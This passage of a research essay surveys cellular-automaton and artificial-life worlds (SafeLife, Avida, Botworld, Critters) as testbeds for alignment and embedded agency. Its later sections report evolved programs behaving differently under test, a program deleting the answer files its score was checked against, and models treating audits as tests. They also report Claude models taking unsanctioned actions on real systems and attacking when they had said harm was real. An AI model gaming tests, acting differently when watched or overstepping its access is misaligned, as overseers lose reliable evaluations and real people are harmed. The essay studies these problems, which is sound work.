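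The worlds with the richest behaviour show the least that resembles a deal. In *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), neural networks control creatures that need energy to survive and can send messages to others nearby. Lu and colleagues measured how much a small change in an incoming message would alter a creature's actions, and found that this sensitivity grew as the creatures evolved. The messages therefore have some influence, but a creature that reacted to messages by reflex would also score highly on this measure. To establish that a message was an offer, an experimenter would have to show that accepting it led to one division of the energy and refusing it led to another.

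*Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents* proposes a relative of Core War whose memory also contains money. Designers would write programs to collect as much money as possible, and could compare different programs by swapping them into the same situation. In the proposed version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs can read each other's code, and both die if they reach no decision within 1,000 steps.

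That deadline would act as a disagreement point, which an experimenter could change by letting one program survive with some of the money. The proposal is a plan with no results, and it leaves open how a powerful program could safely predict another by running a copy of it. A reader objected that counting each agent's money requires someone to draw a boundary around the agent, which an embedded world is supposed to leave out.

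The table compares these worlds with the four conditions, along with two from earlier experiments and games.

| World | Disagreement point | Several possible deals | Signal | Means of holding to a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma | Fixed by the rule | No | No | No |
| Dividing a dollar on a grid | Fixed by the rule | Yes | No | The rule pays out |
| JaxLife | Needs measuring | Yes, in principle | Yes | None built in |
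| Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata | Needs measuring | Yes, many borders | No separate channel | None built in |
| Botworld's trade | Each side keeps its own cargo | No, only one swap | Yes, readable registers | Yes, for one command |
| Proposed relative of Core War | Set by the experimenter | Possible | Yes, readable code | None built in |

None of these worlds meets all four conditions. Botworld comes closest among those that exist, and the missing condition looks fairly easy to add. If Omega held a hundred items worth $1 each instead of one worth $100, Rob could commit to trading only in return for a certain number of them. An experimenter could then vary what each robot would keep if the trade failed. The hard part would be writing robots that work out which offer to make, since two fixed programs would only repeat the division their programmers chose.

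## What these worlds can and cannot show about AI alignment

Most of the worlds described so far came from people who study life, evolution or games. A few came from research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. One is SafeLife, a game for learning agents played on a Life grid. Wainwright and Eckersley (*SafeLife 1.0*, 2019) designed it to measure side effects, which are changes that an agent causes while doing its task but that don't affect its score.

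### Side effects in SafeLife

The agent occupies one square of a 26-by-26 grid whose edges wrap round. At each step it can move one square, or add or remove a live cell beside it. The other cells follow Life's rule, so a small disturbance can spread. Colours show what the cells are worth:

- Blue squares are places to build, and each new live cell there earns three points.
- Red cells are unwanted, and each one removed earns one point.
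- Green cells earn and cost nothing, but their patterns are fragile.
- Yellow cells come from spawners, which create live cells at random, so yellow patterns grow back after a disturbance.

The agent gets one more point for reaching the exit. The test is whether it leaves the green patterns alone even though its score doesn't depend on them. Wainwright and Eckersley rule out any training penalty that singles out green cells, because outside a game nobody could list every side effect in advance.

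The board changes even if the agent does nothing, so comparing it with its starting state would blame the agent for too much. Wainwright and Eckersley compare two runs of the same level instead:

1. One run includes the agent until it finishes, and then continues for 1,000 steps.
2. The other run has no agent and lasts just as long.
3. For each run, the software works out how often each square held a green cell during the last 1,000 steps.
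4. It then finds the cheapest way to turn one of these maps into the other by moving, adding or removing cells.

Moving a cell by *d* squares counts as tanh(*d*/5), and adding or removing a cell counts as 1. A cell one square away from where it would have been counts as about 0.2, and one ten squares away counts as about 0.96, almost as much as a cell that has disappeared.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network to earn more reward. Some agents also received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives results for 100 test levels of each kind, with damage as a share of the maximum possible.

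| Task | Penalty per cell | Task completed | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 48% | 0.35 | none present |
| Build | 1 | 42% | 0.21 | none present |
| Build | 2 | 27% | 0.13 | none present |
| Remove | 0 | 76% | 0.27 | none present |
| Remove | 1 | 70% | 0.19 | none present |
| Remove | 2 | 53% | 0.10 | none present |
| Remove, with spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
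| Remove, with spawners | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Remove, with spawners | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without a penalty, damage fell by 30–50% early in training as the agents learned to concentrate on their task. After that, the agents kept getting better at the task but no safer. The penalty worked fairly well on boards where nothing else moved. On boards with spawners, it applied to every new yellow cell, so the agent destroyed yellow cells as they appeared. With a larger penalty, the agent almost stopped working on its task.

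Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried a less direct penalty called attainable utility preservation. It charges the agent for changing how well it could pursue some other goal:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s, a) = R(s, a) - \lambda\, \big|\, Q(s, a) - Q(s, \varnothing) \,\big|$$

Here *R* is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. *Q* estimates how much the agent could later score on the other goal, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A network learned to compress what the agent saw during 100,000 random steps into a single number. The other goal was to make that number large, and it was not chosen to protect green cells.

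On a building task with spawners, the new agents earned 111% of the ordinary agents' reward and caused 39% of their side effects. Agents trained with the older penalty usually earned no reward on that task. On three tasks without spawners, the new agents' side effects were about 28%, 63% and 75% of the ordinary agents', though on the second of these tasks they also earned less reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder to reach, so an agent can detect the damage by measuring its ability to reach even an arbitrary goal.

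These agents faced the same levels in testing as in training. In a separate experiment that used new levels throughout, they still caused less damage than ordinary agents. A very large penalty made them stop moving. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) instead uses SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent meant to work across tasks, and reports results on levels not used in training.

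Turner and colleagues' penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Wainwright and Eckersley had already pointed out a danger in such comparisons. A driver who judged every action this way might conclude that letting go of the steering wheel was the least disruptive choice.

SafeLife's agent is not part of the physics. Life's rule never applies to it, its network runs on an outside computer, and the eight cells around it neither come alive nor die while it is there. This makes side effects easy to define, because the experimenter can run the level again without the agent. Removing an agent made of cells would leave a hole, and filling that hole with dead cells would be a choice, like choosing a mask. Even an agent that did nothing would affect the cells it touched. SafeLife is therefore good evidence about side effects in a world where damage spreads, but it doesn't test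 embedded agency.

### Finding a glider inside a predictor

A system that predicts sensor readings well may contain information that its users can't see, such as whether a reassuring camera image comes from a safe room or from someone tampering with the camera. *Finding gliders in the game of life* (Paul Christiano, 2022) reduces this problem to two sensors on a Life grid.

The sensors, A and B, are 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires when its cell is live. In Christiano's example, each fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but it actually does so on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. Scientists who don't know Life's rule suspect that something travels from A to B, and they call it a glider. They train a model to predict the readings and want to find how it represents the glider.

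Christiano assumes that the model fills a grid at random with 10% of cells live, runs Life for 1,000 steps and outputs what the two sensors would report. The scientists then look for an explanation of why the model produces so many A–B pairs:

1. Five live cells happen to form a glider on the right path, with a chance of about 0.004%.
2. No debris gets in the way.
3. The glider passes A, and passes B 100 steps later.

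This rough estimate is still too low, but it is 40 times what coincidence would produce. It also provides a test for new cases. When the model predicts another A–B pair, the scientists check whether these events happened inside the model. The pair fails if different gliders set off A and B.

The test would flag gliders from a gun as anomalies because they don't begin as five random cells, but the scientists would want to count them. Christiano suggests looking for the latest event that caused both sensors to fire, which would ignore how the glider arose, but he is unsure whether this can work.

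The scientists also need to avoid splitting an explanation into special cases. Every new example has some rare feature, such as a particular distant cell being live. They could split the explanation into "a glider passes and that cell is live" and "a glider passes and that cell is dead", then drop the first case. The remaining case would still explain almost all the training data but not the new example, so every new example would look suspicious. Christiano hopes to block this by noticing that the argument about the glider doesn't depend on the distant cell.

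Life suits the problem because anyone can check an answer against the grid. However, Christiano's example is a thought experiment, and he didn't train a model. It also depends heavily on the assumption that the model simulates a grid. A network trained on the two sensors could instead learn that B fires 100 steps after A about one time in ten. It would then predict the pairs fairly well without containing anything that corresponds to a glider.

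Christiano calls the sensors "supernatural" because they read cells without touching them. He argues that sensors made of cells would add complexity without changing the analysis. That seems right for finding gliders but less so for detecting tampering. A machine on the grid could fake a glider by switching on the two cells at the right times, but because the sensors aren't made of cells, it couldn't damage them or alter their reports.

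### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

Avida is an evolution experiment in which programs copy themselves and compete for processor time and space (*Monomer abundance distribution patterns as a universal biosignature*, 2011). Random mutations change the copies. A program that performs certain computing tasks runs faster and so replicates faster.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' accounts of unexpected results, including one from Charles Ofria. Ofria wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand mutations, without faster replication confounding the result. So the system paused after every mutation, ran the mutant alone in a test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent.

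Replication rates stayed level at first, then rose. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population.

Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same range as the ordinary ones. This removed the cue and slowed the rise without stopping it. Some programs now performed the tasks that speeded them up only some of the time. A program that performs such a task with probability *p* passes *n* independent tests with probability

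$$(1 - p)^n$$

With one test and *p* equal to one half, half of these programs pass. More tests would catch most of them, but would rarely catch a program that performed the task only occasionally. Ofria eventually solved this by tracking replication in the main population and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors, so there was no separate test to pass.

Selection is enough to explain this behaviour, as it is for the soup programs that skip their copying code during a test. The system deleted mutants that replicated quickly in the test, so only those that didn't survived. Lehman and colleagues compare the behaviour to playing dead in front of a predator, but on their account the programs need not represent a test.

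When the AI company Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports more generally that several properties that let monitors catch AI misbehaviour are weakening.

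### A wish list for an embedded-agent testbed

SafeLife and Avida had other purposes, so neither poses the standard problems of embedded agency. *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, which proposes the relative of Core War that contains money, lists what a dedicated world would need:

- It can express standard dilemmas, including the choice between five and ten dollars, the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.
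- Agents can discover the information they need, because the same program must work in many dilemmas without anyone telling it which one it is in.
- Designers can score agents, swap one for another and compare the results.
- A reliable predictor, again called Omega, can exist inside the world.

The world's physics should not give special help to agents that model themselves or build successors. If those abilities are useful, they should emerge because they help agents earn more money. The simulator should also be fast enough to make searching through many programs practical.

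The hardest item in the proposal is Omega, which it sketches as a version of Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a predictor gives an agent access to a large prize only if it predicts that the agent will make a certain choice. Omega starts with $1,000,000 behind one set of walls and nothing behind another. It searches memory for the agent, copies it, walls in the copy and runs it. If the copy makes the right choice, Omega opens the walls around the money. The agent must find Omega, work out from Omega's code that it runs copies of other programs, and infer which choice earns the prize. The sketch doesn't specify how most of these steps would work.

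Omega must also be safe from the agent it is studying. Options in the proposal include giving Omega read-only memory, letting it take ten turns for each of the agent's, and putting it outside the world. Each makes the experiment easier to run but leaves Omega less embedded.

The proposal's author lists three ways the project could fail:

- Marking where the agent starts may settle the most important question, which is where the agent's boundary lies.
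- The person or algorithm that designs the agents is outside the world, so the setup is still dualist.
- Search may find successful agents that nobody can understand. The author thinks this is the most likely failure.

### Boundaries and scores from outside the world

One proposed answer to the problem of the starting point is to pause the agent and let other programs copy and use its code before it runs. The agent would then have to work out what had happened. This would test whether it can recognise its own copies, although the designer would still have chosen the original boundary.

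The designer's position outside the world seems a less serious problem. A designer can't intervene once the simulation starts, so an agent must either have what it needs to know in its code or be able to discover it. A designer who knew the dilemmas in advance could still write a fixed routine for each one, much as itaibn0 suggested for Flint's smiley face. Under the proposal, testing agents on private environments that their designers had never seen would guard against this.

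Scores are harder to deal with. A reader objected that counting an agent's money requires a boundary around the agent. The author suggested that agents could paint money in their own colour, so that an observer could count it without deciding which cells were the agent. Another suggestion was a counter inside the world that changes only when the agent gains money, though the author admitted this felt "kind of fake".

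Protecting the score counter from agents would rule out some behaviour worth studying, such as tampering. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment with GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving them. The scoring code compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to it and all its rivals. This could happen only because the candidates had access to the answer files. In SafeLife, by contrast, an agent can damage the board but not the score. An experimenter who wants to study tampering could put one score where agents can change it and keep a second, hidden record outside the world.

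### Life's physics and the case for reversible rules

*Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* lists several ways Life differs from our universe. Life has no obvious conservation laws, objects often vanish, and most collisions destroy both objects. Two different states can also lead to the same next state, so the current state doesn't determine the previous one. The essay argues that a reversible rule, under which every state has exactly one predecessor, would remove most of these differences. Known physics is also reversible, to an extremely good approximation.

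Critters is one such rule. It divides the grid into blocks of two by two cells and updates each block separately:

| Live cells in the block | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | All four cells become live |
| 1 | Every cell flips, leaving three live |
| 2 | Nothing changes |
| 3 | Every cell flips and the block makes a half turn, leaving one live |
| 4 | All four cells die |

At the next step, the blocks shift by one cell in each direction, so effects can spread from one block to another. Each arrangement of a block leads to a different result, so the rule can run backwards. On a finite grid, the number of live cells after a step equals the number of dead cells before it, so every second step has the same number of live cells.

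Reversibility changes the answer to Flint's control question. Suppose a grid has *N* cells, of which the designer sets *n* and chance sets the rest. There are 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ equally likely starting grids. A reversible rule never merges two grids into one, so these lead to 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ different final grids. If 2ᴺ⁻ᵐ final grids count as a success, then

$$P(\text{success}) \leq \frac{2^{N-m}}{2^{N-n}} = \frac{1}{2^{\,m-n}}$$

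In Flint's example, *N* is 10⁶⁰ and *n* is 10⁴⁰. Even if up to a tenth of the cells can differ from the smiley face, *m* is about 5 × 10⁵⁹, so the chance of success is practically zero for any design. Christiano made the same point without the formula in the comments on *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*. Under reversible physics, a designer can succeed only by assuming something about the surroundings, for example that they are mostly empty.

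Another commenter there compared this to fuel. To bring one part of a reversible world into a known state, an agent has to scramble another part whose state it knew. Matter used as fuel usually can't also be part of the picture.

Life's rule erases information by merging a huge number of random grids into much simpler fields of ash. A machine that cleared ash in Life would therefore benefit from a way of erasing information that our universe doesn't seem to offer. Such a machine would settle Flint's question for Life, but it would be weaker evidence about how much an agent could control under our physics.

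A reader of the essay on reversible automata asked why a testbed for agency needs to resemble physics. The author replied that they were interested in what kinds of optimization are possible under different constraints. A finite reversible world must eventually return to its starting state, and it visits every state it can reach equally often, so the author concluded that no long-term optimization is possible there. Another reader objected that the starting state still determines which states the world can reach. Both points seem right. An agent can't keep a finite reversible world in a chosen state forever, but a designer can choose which cycle of states it repeats.

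Critters is also much harder to build in than Life. pcallahan (2019), in *Any serious survey of constructions in Margolus Critters?*, notes that it can support a digital computer but that a glider gun is impossible, because a gun would create live cells without limit. In Life, colliding gliders can turn into a stationary object, but in Critters at least one glider must leave, carrying away the information needed to run the collision backwards.

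pcallahan proposes feeding a universal constructor with an endless stream of gliders from outside, much as sunlight feeds a plant. The machine would give off a cloud of other gliders as waste heat. A single cell can already split a suitable stream. For every five gliders that arrive, two carry on, one goes up, one goes down and one goes back. But pcallahan had only parts of a constructor, and one unsolved problem was how to remove an object if it is there while leaving everything unchanged if it isn't.

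Other readers recommended continuous automata such as Lenia, whose creatures are much sturdier, but only when the physics is specially tuned. No existing world combines sturdy patterns, conservation laws and a well-developed set of parts.

### Agents that are costly to build and hard to understand

Building an agent that reasons takes a great deal of work in every strict automaton. The wish list describes Life as too verbose for writing dilemmas by hand and Botworld as fairly complex.

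Some useful results don't require a working agent. Soares deduced AIXItl's failure from Botworld's rules, and the limit on control in a reversible grid follows from a counting argument. Software can also do some of the construction, as in Digital Red Queen, where a language model wrote warriors. These approaches work for proofs and short programs, but they don't help explain how a learner comes to model itself or its rivals, because studying that requires an agent large enough to learn.

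If search did produce such an agent, its designers might not understand it. According to the wish list, they could run experiments on it or ask it questions, as people do with one another. Experiments can work. Ofria traced the odd behaviour in Avida to the test's fixed inputs, and randomising them weakened the effect. This worked because the cue was simple, but an agent that responded to many cues would be much harder to diagnose. Christiano's method is meant to scale to models too large for people to read, but nobody knows whether it would work on an agent that search had found.

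### Selection and training

Evolution may also be a poor stand-in for how developers train AI systems. In a program soup, whatever leaves copies persists. Developers usually train a single network by calculating how to adjust its weights to improve a score they have chosen. So an evolved replicator may reveal little about what kind of goal, if any, a trained network represents.

Lehman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of digital evolution. In open-ended evolution, organisms simply compete for resources. In the other kind, which resembles animal breeding, a researcher writes a fitness function that scores candidates. The second kind is closer to AI training, because in both cases the result depends on a measure that someone wrote.

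Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning can both find high scores that don't match what the designers wanted. GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. It evolved a program that always returned an empty list, which passed. Turner and colleagues mention a reinforcement learning agent that was supposed to make progress in a race but collected rewards at checkpoints instead of finishing.

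This supports using evolved systems to find weaknesses in a test or a score, but not to predict how often a trained model will exploit a weakness or what it will do in a new situation. Both depend on the network, its data and the training method, none of which Avida reproduces.

### Language-model agents on real computers

A stronger objection is that researchers no longer need toy worlds to see these problems. AI agents now run programs, edit files and use networks on real computers. They may be able to change the files that hold their own instructions, tools and test results.

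Recent incidents show that it can be unclear where a test ends. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The evaluation's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

In a separate AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

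In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation in simulated copies. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies. What an agent says it believes may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do, which weakens one of the replies in the wish list about agents that nobody can understand.

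No experiment on a grid has closely reproduced the problem that alignment researchers worry about. Tests on current models are much better evidence of how those models behave than a Life pattern or an Avida organism.

Small worlds still have the advantage that an observer can know everything that happened. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth case. A wider search then covered roughly 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million in detail. On a grid, by contrast, an experimenter can store the whole history, change one cell and run it again. Automata are therefore useful for checking whether a definition of an agent, a side effect or a commitment holds up in an exact case before anyone applies it to a system too large to inspect.

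The table sets out how far the work on each question has got.

| Question | What researchers have shown | World | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a learner avoid side effects that nobody listed? | One method cut them to 39% of the ordinary level on a task with random events | SafeLife | An agent made of cells, and a definition of "no action" for it |
| Can observers find a concept inside a predictor? | A method in outline, with known gaps | Life, as a thought experiment | A trained predictor, and sensors that a machine can tamper with |
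| Can selection alone make programs behave differently under test? | Yes | Avida and a Z80 program soup | Programs that represent the test |
| Can a small region control a large random grid? | No under reversible rules; unknown in Life | Reversible automata; Life | A reliable way to clear ash |
| Can a pattern survive disturbances it never met in training? | Yes, many kinds | Lenia | Hazards that require memory or prediction |
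| Can an agent gain by letting others read its code? | A hand-written program can; AIXItl can't if it controls only its output | Botworld | A learner that discovers the trade |
| Does conflict produce agents that model their rivals? | Programs evolved counters to one another without such models | Tierra and Core War | A world where studying a rival is worth the time |
| Do patterns bargain over territory? | No clear case | Several grid worlds | Fallbacks that experimenters can vary, and agents that can respond to them |
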